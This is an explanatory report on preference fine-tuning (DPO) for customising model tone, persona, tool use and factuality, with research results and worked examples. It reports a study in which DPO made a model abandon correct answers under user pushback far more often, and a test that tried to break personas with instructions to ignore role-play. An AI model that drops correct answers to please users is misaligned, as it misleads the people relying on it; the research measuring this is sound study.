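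π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × (frequency of y among preferred answers / its frequency among rejected ones)^(1/β)

What counts is how much more common an answer is on the preferred side, so neither side has to be good in absolute terms.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they appear to. Better preferred answers produced large gains on a chat benchmark, but on GSM8K's school maths problems, replacing low-quality preferred answers with the best ones added only 1.1 points. Most of Geng and colleagues' 11 benchmarks also test knowledge, reasoning or code. A company tuning its assistant's tone is closer to the chat case, so it should probably spend most of its effort on improving the preferred answers.

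A positive gap isn't always enough, either. The starting model got worse when it was trained to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from the 32-billion or 14-billion versions. In these runs, both the preferred and the rejected answers became less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect that training was suppressing good behaviour.

### Who should write the answers?

Ai2 used delta learning in its own models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), further SFT on answers from Qwen3 32B hurt Ai2's reasoning model, but similar answers helped when paired with much worse ones from Qwen3 0.6B. For the ordinary chat model, Ai2 combined such pairs with GPT-judged pairs and multi-turn conversations. DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter version's score on a maths benchmark from 65.1 to 79.6.

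Always using the same two models has a drawback, because the preferred and rejected answers then differ in every way the two models' usual writing differs. Curci and colleagues started with a preference dataset of answers from many models, ranked by a judge. They then made new versions, each with answers from just one larger and one smaller model, and trained a model with 1 billion weights on the original and each new version. The original data raised the model's average score by 4.8 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.1 points on average.

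Qwen3 4B's preferred answers were longer than Qwen3 0.6B's rejected ones 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. For maths answers from another pair of models, a simple classifier that saw only formatting could perfectly separate preferred from rejected answers. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge gave better results than the single-pair average for three of the four models trained, but much worse results than the judged data. The experiments didn't remove the style differences directly, so the evidence about the cause is only suggestive. It also fits poorly with Geng and colleagues' success with single pairs, and the choice of models may matter a lot.

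A model can inherit habits from the models that wrote its training pairs, including habits that are not visible in individual pairs. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often Olmo 3 7B abandoned a correct answer when a user objected. DPO raised this rate from 12% to 32%, although the training data contained no obvious examples of giving in. Qwen3 32B, which wrote many of the preferred answers, gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Training only on pairs from these two models produced a rate of 35%, and reversing the labels reduced it to 0.6%. Testing the two Qwen models beforehand could have revealed this problem, which would not have been apparent from reading a sample of the pairs.

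Another option is to sample both answers from the model being tuned, with the same prompt. Both answers are then equally likely to be long or to contain emojis, so their source adds no bias. Raters may still favour longer answers.

The model's own answers also show which faults it has. With a neutral system message, GPT-4.1 mini already averaged 2.5 out of 4 on OpenAI's enthusiasm scale, where 2 means "pleasant". The deliberately curt rejected answers therefore show a fault the model mostly doesn't have. Its ordinary replies would be more realistic rejected answers.

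Some evidence supports mixing in the starting model's own answers as the rejected ones. When Pan and colleagues did this in 10% of the data, with high-quality preferred answers, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4. A share of 20% gave 39.2. Truthfulness fell by about 2 points in the high-quality case. With low-quality preferred answers, the 10% share raised the AlpacaEval score only from 25.8 to 27.7.

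The preferred answers can also come from the model being trained. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a 3-billion-parameter model, and its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on the same preferred answers instead lowered the score to 62.7.

### How many pairs?

OpenAI recommends thousands to tens of thousands of examples, far more than the platforms' minimums of 3 or 10. That seems high for a simple change of tone, and OpenAI's own example uses 500 pairs.

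Choosing pairs carefully can reduce the number needed. Lee and colleagues had 16,500 pairs of maths solutions and used a model to score the reasoning in each solution. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest quality gaps matched or beat training on all of them. Even training on just the top 1,000 raised accuracy by up to 2 points on easier maths problems and 2.3 on harder ones.

More data can also strengthen unwanted behaviour. When Blank and colleagues trained on random subsets of the Olmo 3 pairs, the model's tendency to give in to users grew with subset size, roughly in step with how well the model learned the preferences. It took at least 75,000 pairs to reach the full DPO model's level. Ai2 found that stopping early was important, so it treats dataset size as a setting to tune.

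These experiments mostly concern general ability, and a brand's tone is probably easier to learn than maths. It is reasonable to start with a few hundred clean pairs, train one model on half of them and another on all of them, and compare the replies. If the model trained on all the pairs is clearly better, more pairs may help.

The prompts should also vary. OpenAI's 500 questions consist of 10 seed questions and 49 variations on each. The script generated each variation without showing the model the earlier ones, so some may be near-duplicates.

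### How much do wrong labels matter?

Random mistakes weaken the training signal. Suppose everyone would prefer the warm answer, but 10% of labels are reversed at random across many similar pairs. The loss is then lowest at a finite margin, as it is when raters disagree. That margin is log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and it falls to 0.85 with 30% of labels reversed and to 0.2 with 45%. It still favours the warm answer as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed.

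In the experiment by Zhang, Zhou and Cai described earlier, reversing 30% of the labels lowered plain DPO's win rate by about 14 points.

Mistakes that follow a pattern are harder to deal with than random ones, because the model learns the pattern. If tired raters always choose the longer answer, collecting more of their labels reinforces the model's bias towards length.

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data before training Llama 3 8B with DPO. The best method overall used six reward models and removed any pair for which most of them scored the rejected answer higher. The table gives the average score a separate reward model gave the tuned model's answers.

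| Dataset | No cleaning | Remove suspect pairs | Reverse their labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing the suspect labels was worse than leaving them unchanged on three of the four datasets. If the reward models are wrong about a pair, removing it wastes some data, but reversing it adds a false label. The separate reward model may share some of the six models' biases, which would make this method look better than it is. For a company with an unusual house style, general-purpose reward models could easily flag the best pairs as mislabelled, so a person should check the flagged pairs.

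Labels based on model size are noisy too. They matched GPT-4o's labels on 80.5% of Geng and colleagues' pairs, and training on either set gave similar results. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked such labels against known correct answers, which could show the better response in only about a fifth of the pairs. The labels were right for about 66% of those pairs on reasoning tasks and 84% to 89% on agent tasks.

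Wrong labels don't always prevent gains. Lee and colleagues trained a model to prefer incorrect maths solutions to correct ones, and its maths accuracy still rose slightly. All four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions raised accuracy from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Part of the gain from preference training may therefore depend little on which final answer was right. This tolerance probably doesn't extend to training for tone, where only the label identifies the tone the company wants.

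### Testing on new prompts

A test set should contain only prompts that are new to the model. If the rebuilt Good Vibes Corp file has four pairs about the gadget, a random split could put three in training and one in the test set. The model would then be tested on a question it had seen, and possibly on the same answers. The company should group related questions, then assign each whole group to training, validation or testing.

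OpenAI's example keeps its questions in order and uses the last 50 for testing. The script implies that 49 of these are variations on one seed question about faster shipping. The test shows whether warmth carries over to a topic that barely appears in training, but it covers almost no other topics. Holding out several topics would be much more informative.

Fireworks AI's *Fireworks Agent*, an automated tuning service, sets aside 20% of the data for testing when a customer uploads a single dataset, but it also accepts a separate test set. A separate test set is the better option for customers with several pairs per question.

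High preference accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't show that the model writes better answers. If the preferred answer is always the longer one in the test pairs, as in the training pairs, a model that has learned only to favour length will score 100%. On a test set with the four balanced combinations, it would score about 50%. Curci and colleagues saw a similar problem during training, where preference accuracy was about 27% higher with single-pair data than with the original data, even though the resulting models did worse on benchmarks.

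Even a balanced set of pairs tests only how the model ranks answers that someone else wrote. The company also needs to generate replies to the held-out questions with both the original and the tuned model, shuffle them, and ask people to choose between them without knowing which model wrote which. Fireworks AI's service does something similar with an automated judge. OpenAI's enthusiasm scale would be a poor judge because it counts emojis and exclamation marks as signs of enthusiasm, so it can't show whether the model has learned anything beyond using them.

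Fifty questions are also too few to detect a modest improvement. If people prefer the tuned model's reply on 30 of them, its win rate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. With 400 questions and the same win rate, the interval would run from about 55% to 65%.

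## What can preference fine-tuning customise?

Preference fine-tuning works best when a model can already give the kind of answer its owner wants but usually doesn't. Researchers and vendors have used it to change a model's tone, formatting and persona, to teach it when to call a tool or ask a question, and to reduce factual errors. The evidence is strongest for style, where ordinary DPO has worked on several models. For tool use and factual accuracy, the most careful studies used modified versions of DPO, which a hosted platform may not offer.

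### Tone and brand voice

OpenAI and AWS both recommend DPO for adjusting tone and style. OpenAI supports this with its Good Vibes Corp example, in which it trained GPT-4.1 mini for two passes on 400 synthetic pairs, with β at 0.1. It had GPT-4.1 score the replies to 50 test questions for friendliness and enthusiasm on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means pleasant and 3 means energetic and friendly. The mean score rose from 2.525 to about 2.98.

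OpenAI publishes one reply from each model to a customer who asks about upgrading to faster delivery while a package is still being processed. The original model answered that this depends on the store's policies and suggested contacting customer service. The tuned model began "Hi! I'd be happy to help with that", said there was "a good chance" of faster delivery, and offered to check the order. Its reply has no emojis, so in this case at least the training taught more than decoration. But the training also changed the content of the answer, as the tuned model now speaks for the store and nothing in its prompt supports the "good chance".

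This is a vendor showing how to use its product. The measurement is rough because it covers one training run, with a model as the only judge and no margin of error. Fifty scores with a mean of 2.525 would add up to 126.25, so the judge either gave fractional scores or scored fewer than 50 replies.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI never compared the tuned model with an untuned model given the instruction that had produced the preferred answers. The warm gadget answer, with its emojis and exclamation marks, fits OpenAI's description of a score of 4. If the other preferred answers are similar, the untuned model with the instruction would have scored well above 2.98. So the example shows that DPO can make a model friendlier without an instruction, but gives no reason to think DPO works better than an instruction.

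Research on toxic language, which is partly a matter of tone, provides better evidence. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, trained four models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations of Wikipedia text. They then gave each model 1,199 prompts known to provoke extremely toxic writing and used a separate classifier to score the toxicity of the output from 0 to 1.

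| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 |

Preference fine-tuning with the same data and method reduced toxicity by between 50% and 62% in four quite different models. These were base models, trained only to predict text, so a model already trained as an assistant would probably improve less.

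### Format and length

DPO changes formatting very easily, as Geng and colleagues' experiment with section headings showed.

Preference training may rely on formatting even when nobody means to teach it. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) looked for this inside two Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal representation into thousands of features, many of which match a recognisable concept such as flattery or code syntax. They froze the models and used the pairs in UltraFeedback to train a small add-on that could only turn these features up or down.

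The add-on raised the share of active features related to style and formatting by 155% in the smaller model and 256% in the larger one. It lowered the share related to topics like ethics, safety and honesty by 44% and 54%. The researchers then switched off its changes to one group of features at a time to see how much of the improvement in the training loss depended on each group.

| Changes switched off | Improvement lost, 2B model | Improvement lost, 9B model |
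|---|---|---|
| Style and formatting | 58% | 21% |
| Ethics, safety and honesty | 1% | 6% |

So the add-on fitted people's preferences largely by changing presentation, at least in the smaller model. The study used SimPO rather than DPO, and training an add-on at a single layer might produce different shortcuts than ordinary training does. The automated process that sorted the features into groups agreed only moderately with human labels in some cases.

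There is less direct evidence on length. The longer summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' models were a by-product of training, and that training used RLHF rather than DPO. In principle, length should be easy to change because it depends largely on one repeated choice, whether to stop. A model with a 20% chance of stopping after each sentence writes five sentences on average. Raising that chance to 50% reduces the average to two, and requires only a fourfold increase in the odds of stopping.

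### Persona

A persona has to show in replies on any subject, so it is a harder target than a friendly greeting. AI companies call this kind of work character training, but publish few details of how they do it. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, released the first open version and used it to give 11 personas to each of three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B. The personas ranged from humorous and poetic to deliberately malicious. For each persona, the method had four steps:

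1. The researchers wrote a "constitution" of about ten statements in the first person. One line for the humorous persona begins "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
2. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the constitution in its system message. These were the preferred answers. The model to be trained answered the same prompts without any such instruction, and these were the rejected ones.
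3. DPO trained the model on the pairs, with β at 0.1, a small SFT-style term on the preferred answers and an extra penalty for drift.
4. The tuned model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and SFT trained it on these.

The rejected answers here were the model's ordinary replies, so the pairs showed the change the researchers wanted, along with any other differences between GLM's writing and the smaller model's.

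The training mostly changed the style of the models' answers rather than their content. For example, when a user asks where to buy steroids, the original Llama replies "I can't help with that." The sarcastic version doesn't help either, but suggests that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

Maiya and colleagues also made the comparison that OpenAI left out. They gave the untrained models a persona through a system prompt or through activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal representation as it writes. They then tried to break the persona by adding instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer naturally. A classifier predicted from each reply which of the 11 personas the model was supposed to have.

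The prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering held up well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. The trained models were the most robust on average, and those trained with all four steps did better than those trained with DPO alone.

In a second test, the original model answered the first question in its usual style, and a tuned model then responded to "Tell me more". The table shows how well the classifier recognised the persona in the second reply, with 1 being perfect.

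| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO stage only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own writing | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

DPO alone therefore made the persona fairly durable, but a conversation that began in another style could still make the model lose it. Hosted DPO is closest to the first row.

GLM 4.5 Air, used as a judge, also rated the fully trained models as more coherent than the prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. The same model had generated the preferred answers, so its ratings may have been biased towards its own style.

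These controlled comparisons across three models are the best evidence here that training can do something more reliably than a prompt can. The advantage matters less in products such as an assistant for parcel enquiries, where few users will tell it to drop its persona. All three models are small, and larger ones may follow a system prompt more faithfully.

### When to call a tool, ask back or decline

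Many assistants can call tools, which are programs that look something up or carry out an action. Suppose Good Vibes Corp's assistant has a tool that finds an order by its number. It should call the tool if the customer gives the number, ask for the number if the customer leaves it out, and say it can't help if the customer wants tomorrow's weather. (Refusing harmful requests is a different problem.)

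Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara (2025), in *When2Call*, built a dataset to teach and test these choices. They started with questions that need a tool, then had a model rewrite copies so that either a required detail was missing or the available tools couldn't provide the answer. Each preference pair contains the right behaviour and a wrong one, such as making up an answer.

NVIDIA's Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B was trained in three ways. The first version had SFT on existing tool-calling data, the second had SFT that included the new examples, and the third had the same SFT as the first, followed by reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), a relative of DPO. The last two rows of the table come from a separate benchmark.

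| | SFT on existing data | SFT with When2Call | SFT, then RPO on When2Call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the right behaviour | 49.1% | 68.2% | 70.0% |
| Invents a tool when it has none | 19% | 7.0% | 1.2% |
| Makes the right call when a tool fits | 62.2% | 57.5% | 62.5% |
| Makes no call when the tools are irrelevant | 36.3% | 61.0% | 78.1% |

SFT on the new examples produced most of the gain in the first row, but it also made the model too cautious, so the model made fewer correct calls. RPO made the model more restrained without this drop. A model with 4 billion weights showed a similar pattern, although RPO lowered its rate of correct calls from 57.9% to 54.0%.

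Part of RPO's advantage may come from its data. Half of its pairs contrasted a correct tool call with a faulty one, such as one with a missing or wrong detail, and the SFT version had no equivalent. The study is good evidence that preference pairs can teach a model when to act, but weaker evidence that they beat SFT by this much.

*Customize Amazon Nova in Amazon SageMaker AI using Direct Preference Optimization* is a product demonstration in which AWS applied ordinary DPO to the same data. AWS trained Nova Micro for one pass over the data, using LoRA and a β of 0.1. The model's F1 score against the expected outputs rose from 0.26 to 0.46. AWS reports this as an 81% increase, though the rounded scores give 77%. ROUGE-1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the expected one, rose from 0.38 to 0.52.

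These are large gains, but AWS had no SFT version for comparison and didn't report how often the tuned model called a tool when it shouldn't have. AWS also used a model as a judge, which chose the tuned model's answers over the dataset's correct ones 66% of the time. But it also chose the untuned model's answers over the correct ones 56% of the time, so it can't have been a good guide to correctness.

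A later demonstration, AWS's *Improve your agent’s tool-calling accuracy with SFT and DPO on Amazon SageMaker*, is more informative because it separates the two stages. AWS trained three small open models with SFT on 15,000 examples, then with DPO on 9,000 pairs, and tested them with NVIDIA's script.

| Model | Untuned | After SFT | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46.5% | 53.4% | 62.7% |
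| Qwen3 0.6B | 47.6% | 56.1% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 41.6% | 60.4% | 71.1% |

DPO added 6 to 11 points to the SFT results. AWS didn't try DPO alone, or SFT on the preferred answers from the same 9,000 pairs, so some of that gain might come from more training on more data.

One result comes from a paying customer, Rogo AI, whose assistant for financial analysts splits complex questions into simpler searches. To answer "how fast is company X growing", for example, it should look up annual recurring revenue. In its December 2024 announcement, OpenAI reported that SFT had worked poorly on unfamiliar questions of this kind, and that preference fine-tuning fixed the problem and raised accuracy on Rogo's own benchmark from 75% to over 80%. The result is encouraging, but it isn't a reliable guide to what customers can expect, because OpenAI chose which customer to feature and didn't report the number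 of preference pairs or the score after SFT.

### Fewer factual errors

Ordinary preference labels can make a model less accurate, because people may prefer a fluent, confident answer to a correct one. Fine-tuning can reduce errors only if the labels reflect which answer is true.

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023) was an early demonstration that preference fine-tuning can make models more factual. It introduced two ways of estimating how truthful a long answer is, and used preference training to favour the more truthful answers. Training with either estimate reliably reduced the number of incorrect facts. All the models had 7 billion weights, but some had already been through RLHF, which makes the result more relevant to someone tuning a finished assistant.

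Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, use a simpler kind of label, marking each answer as factual or not. Their method, F-DPO, makes two changes:

- If the preferred answer in a pair is less factual than the rejected one, the method swaps them.
- If only one of the two answers is factual, the loss asks for a larger margin between them.

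F-DPO also adds answers with deliberate errors to the training data. Across seven open models with 1 to 14 billion weights, it led to fewer errors than ordinary DPO or no tuning. For Qwen3 8B, the rate of hallucinations (made-up claims) fell from 0.424 to 0.084.

A customer of a hosted platform can't change the loss, but can make the swaps before uploading the file. For Good Vibes Corp, this would mean checking each answer about warranties or returns against the company's policy, and never marking a wrong answer as preferred because it was friendlier.

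A model can lower its error rate by saying less, so it is worth counting correct claims as well as wrong ones. For example, an answer with eight correct claims and four wrong ones has an error rate of 33%. Cutting it to four correct claims brings the rate to zero, but the user also loses the other four correct claims.

### Making an existing ability the default

In most of these cases, the model could already do what its developers wanted. GPT-4.1 mini wrote its own warm answers. A system prompt could also produce Maiya and colleagues' personas, though less reliably. For tool use, *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a simple linear classifier can detect from a model's internal representation whether a question needs a tool, before the model generates any text, although the model doesn't always act on that information.

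We would expect this from the formula for DPO's ideal model, which multiplies the probabilities that responses already have. In the earlier example with two answers, the probability of the better one rose from 10% to near certainty at a β of 0.1. If it had started at one in a million, it would have reached only about 2%.

Before paying for a job, a company can therefore ask the untuned model for the behaviour it wants, with a clear instruction and perhaps a few examples. If the model produces that behaviour at least some of the time, DPO can reinforce it. Factual accuracy only partly fits this pattern. Training can favour true claims that the model already tends to make, but the model can't learn how long Good Vibes Corp's warranty lasts from a preference for accuracy.

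### What changes inside the model?

A language model scores a token by multiplying that token's own list of numbers with the model's internal representation, entry by entry, and adding up the results. *MetaSteer* (2026) points out that the gap between two tokens' log-probabilities therefore depends on the representation in only one direction, the difference between their two lists. For a single choice between two tokens, DPO pushes the representation along that direction.

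Real representations have thousands of entries, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the representation is (1, 2), and a reply could begin with "Happy", whose list is (0, 1), or "Provide", whose list is (2, 1). "Happy" scores 2 and "Provide" scores 4, which makes "Provide" about 7.4 times as likely as "Happy". If training shifts the representation to (−0.5, 2), "Happy" still scores 2 but "Provide" scores only 1, so "Happy" is now 2.7 times as likely, even though the model's knowledge of both words is unchanged.

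A whole reply involves many such choices, and the shift has to come from changes to the weights in earlier layers. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, traced these changes in GPT-2 Medium. They first trained a classifier on about 560,000 online comments to find the direction in the representation that marks toxic text. Next they found 128 neurons that push most strongly in this direction, many of which make swear words or insults more likely. (A neuron here is a small unit that responds to a certain pattern in the representation and then adds its own contribution to it.)

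DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208, yet it barely changed any of the weights, including those of the toxic neurons. These neurons became less active because many tiny changes in earlier layers had moved the representation away from the patterns that activate them. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to write toxic text without removing it.

Yang and colleagues found that this explanation was incomplete. In each of their four models, they set the neurons most closely tied to toxicity to their post-DPO activity levels and left everything else as it was before DPO. This reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The rest came from small shifts spread across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the model away from toxic language and the others moved it closer, so toxicity fell overall.

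Adjusting all the neurons that had moved in the helpful direction instead produced more than DPO's full effect in GPT-2 and Mistral, 85% of it in Llama and 94% in Gemma. Editing the neurons' activity directly, without any training, could also match or beat DPO, which is further evidence that the models were already capable of writing civil text.

*Alignment is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that preference training mainly affects one middle layer. Chaudhury copied the internal representation of a tuned Llama 3.2 1B into the untuned version, one layer at a time. But the representation at a middle layer already carries the effects of every layer before it, so a strong result there doesn't show that the training changed that layer most. The comparison also used only 80 pairs, and the two models, Meta's base model and its finished assistant, differ by much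 more than DPO. Yang and colleagues' before-and-after comparison is more convincing.

The old behaviour is still present, so it can come back. When Lee and colleagues made seven of the toxic neurons ten times as sensitive, the tuned model's toxicity rose from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before tuning. This doesn't conflict with Yang and colleagues' finding that such neurons explain little of DPO's effect, because a few strongly amplified neurons could outweigh DPO's change, however DPO produced it. Similarly, a model that Good Vibes Corp tunes to be warm may still be able to be curt.

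## What can it not customise, and what works instead?

Preference fine-tuning is a poor way to teach a model new facts or skills, keep it up to date, or guarantee that it never does something. A tuned model may also behave unpredictably on prompts that differ from its training pairs. Most of these problems have a cheaper and more reliable solution, such as looking up the answer or checking the reply with software. DPO can still teach a model some new things, despite the common claim that it can't.

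### Can DPO teach anything new?

OpenAI's guide lists "learning completely new tasks" among the things DPO is not good for, but the formula for DPO's ideal model has no such limit. The formula multiplies the starting odds of one answer against another by exp(reward gap/β), so it rules out only answers that start with a probability of exactly zero, and language models normally give every answer some probability.

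Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of one in a billion, and its reward is 3 higher than that of anything else the model might write. At β = 0.5, its odds grow by a factor of about 400, to only 4 in 10 million. At β = 0.1, they grow by a factor of about 10^13, and the right answer becomes almost certain.

Real training jobs usually fall far short of this because someone has to put the right answer in the training data, and that answer won't help with the next question unless the model also learns how to find such answers. The loss can also fall just because the wrong answer becomes less likely, while the right one stays at a probability of one in a billion.

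Razin and colleagues demonstrated this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding one is generally much harder. They generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks with ten points each, and paired a correct route through each network with an incorrect one. They trained Pythia-1B, a model with 1 billion weights, on the training pairs with the DPO loss.

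The tuned model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly better than a separate reward model's 98.0%. But when the researchers asked the tuned model to write one route for each of the 1,200 networks, none was correct. They got the same outcome with values of β from 0.005 to 0.1.

A model can learn to rank a pair correctly by making the right answer only slightly more likely relative to the wrong one. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can rank every answer correctly by a given margin even if the total probability of correct answers grows by no more than a factor of exp(margin/β). If the margin equals β, that factor is only about 2.7. The bound is very loose for large margins, so the theorem shows that DPO can teach a model to rank answers without teaching it to generate correct ones, but not that this always happens.

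The test could also have missed a small improvement. If a network has only one Hamiltonian cycle, a random ordering of its ten points has about a 1 in 181,000 chance of describing it. A model ten times more likely to succeed would probably still have failed on all 1,200 networks. It matters more to a customer that a model can have 99% preference accuracy and never produce a right answer.

### Skills and reasoning

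For a skill the model lacks, it usually makes sense to start with SFT on worked examples, which directly raises the probability of each correct step. Once the model succeeds some of the time, RFT can reinforce its successes. (For Hamiltonian cycles on ten points, a short program would be better than either.)

RFT is now the usual choice for reasoning. *G3PO* (2026) describes a shift in post-training from rewards based on human preferences to rewards based on what a program can verify, such as whether a maths answer is correct. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training favours those that score above the group's average.

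RFT also requires the model to have some initial skill, because it learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of including a correct one. If it were guessing a Hamiltonian cycle at random, that chance would be about 1 in 23,000. Researchers still disagree about whether verifiable rewards give models new reasoning abilities or mostly make existing ones more reliable.

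DPO can also improve reasoning. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on maths problems, using a program to sort the model's answers into correct and incorrect. The table shows accuracy on three sets of problems.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
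| DPO on answers from the starting model | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, with new answers from the latest model every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, with new answers at every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

DPO matched GRPO once it trained on answers from a recent version of the model, so the loss wasn't the obstacle. Hosted DPO corresponds to the second row, which still shows a gain of about 6 points on Math500. A customer could get closer to the third row by running several jobs in sequence, generating and checking new answers before each one.

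In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026), DPO improved reasoning by teaching models to choose a better method. The researchers prompted models to attempt 450 maths problems using eight strategies, such as working backwards, and had another model score each attempt. They then paired the best attempt at each problem with the others. After training, the seven models chose the best strategy for 68–78% of problems, up from 35–46%, and accuracy rose by up to 6.6 points. The models could already use these strategies when told to, so DPO again made an existing ability the default.

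Results elsewhere are less consistent. *StatLLaMA* (2026) reports that GRPO badly damaged a statistics model's general reasoning at some settings, while DPO restored or improved it without reducing the model's statistical ability. In the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), DPO on the data behind *Olmo 3*'s reasoning gains at first made the model less accurate than it was after SFT. The model was a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only some of its weights, and DPO helped only after the developers switched off the mechanisms that spread tokens evenly across experts. Curci and colleagues trained Qwen2 1.5B on answers from five pairs of models, one pair at a time. On average, it gained 0.5 points on MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K.

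### Facts the model doesn't know

Most of the evidence on teaching facts comes from SFT. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), researchers sorted factual questions by how reliably Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to repeat known ones. Learning them also made it less accurate on facts it already knew. After 50 passes through a file of unknown facts, the model correctly answered only 56% of test questions in the category it had known best. Stopping early kept this at 96%, but by then the model had learned few of the new facts.

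A follow-up, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), shows that SFT can teach a model new facts but can also reduce its accuracy on facts it already knew. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, learned about 95% of the unknown ones, but its accuracy on other facts it had known fell by about 15 points from its peak. There was no such decline when the training file contained only known facts.

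The forgetting seems to come mainly from interference between similar names. After learning that a made-up city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model began making mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the new places had random codes for names, the model forgot almost nothing, even after a million new facts.

The remedy that worked best was to penalise drift from a frozen copy of the model made after one pass through the known facts. This reduced the loss to about 2 points, and the model still learned nearly as many new facts. LoRA, which many hosted jobs use, helped much less.

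It is unclear how far these results apply to DPO. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that it might have similar effects, but left this for future work. DPO could also make one wrong answer more likely while training against another. Suppose Good Vibes Corp's warranty lasts two years, and a pair has "two years" as the preferred answer and "one year" as the rejected one. Training could satisfy the loss by making "one year" less likely, and some of its probability could go to "three years".

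*Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) deals with this by repeatedly asking the model for its current answer and using it as the rejected answer. If the model changes its answer from "one year" to "three years", then "three years" becomes the rejected answer in the next round. A form of DPO can therefore teach a model specific facts, but it needs new answers from the model throughout training, which an ordinary hosted job doesn't provide.

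Retrieval usually works better. Software searches the company's documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, so the model can take the warranty period from there instead of relying on what it learned in training. The company can correct a mistake by editing one document, and the reply can cite its source. The search may still find the wrong passage, or the model may misreport the right one. Preference pairs can help with the second problem if the preferred answers follow the supplied passage and the rejected ones contradict it.

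### Information that changes daily

Facts that a model learns in a training job stay as they were at the time of training. A shop that trained its prices into a model would need a new job after every price change, and each job would have to override the prices learned in the one before. Order status is even less suitable for training because it is different for every customer.

The model should look up this kind of information with a tool, such as a search of the orders database. Training can still make the model better at deciding when to use the tool, as in the When2Call experiments.

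### Rules that must never be broken

Training can make compliance violations much rarer, but it can't guarantee that one will never happen. OpenAI lists legal, ethical and safety compliance among the uses of DPO, and Microsoft lists compliance among the uses of fine-tuning in general.

For example, suppose an insurer's assistant wrongly promises payment in 1 of every 100 replies, and training reduces this to 1 in 10,000. That would be an excellent result, but an assistant that writes 5,000 replies a day would still make such a promise every two days on average.

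Low rates are also hard to verify. If 300 test replies contain no violations, the insurer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. To be as confident that it is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 replies with no violations. Even then, the estimate would hold only for prompts like those in the test.

Software should enforce rules about actions. If the assistant has no access to the payment system, it can't pay a claim, whatever it writes. Rules about wording are harder to enforce. A filter that blocks "we will pay" would miss "the money should reach you by Friday", and a second model that checks replies can also make mistakes. Where a wrong sentence would do serious damage, it is safest to have software insert fixed, approved wording or have a person review the reply.

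### Prompts unlike the training pairs

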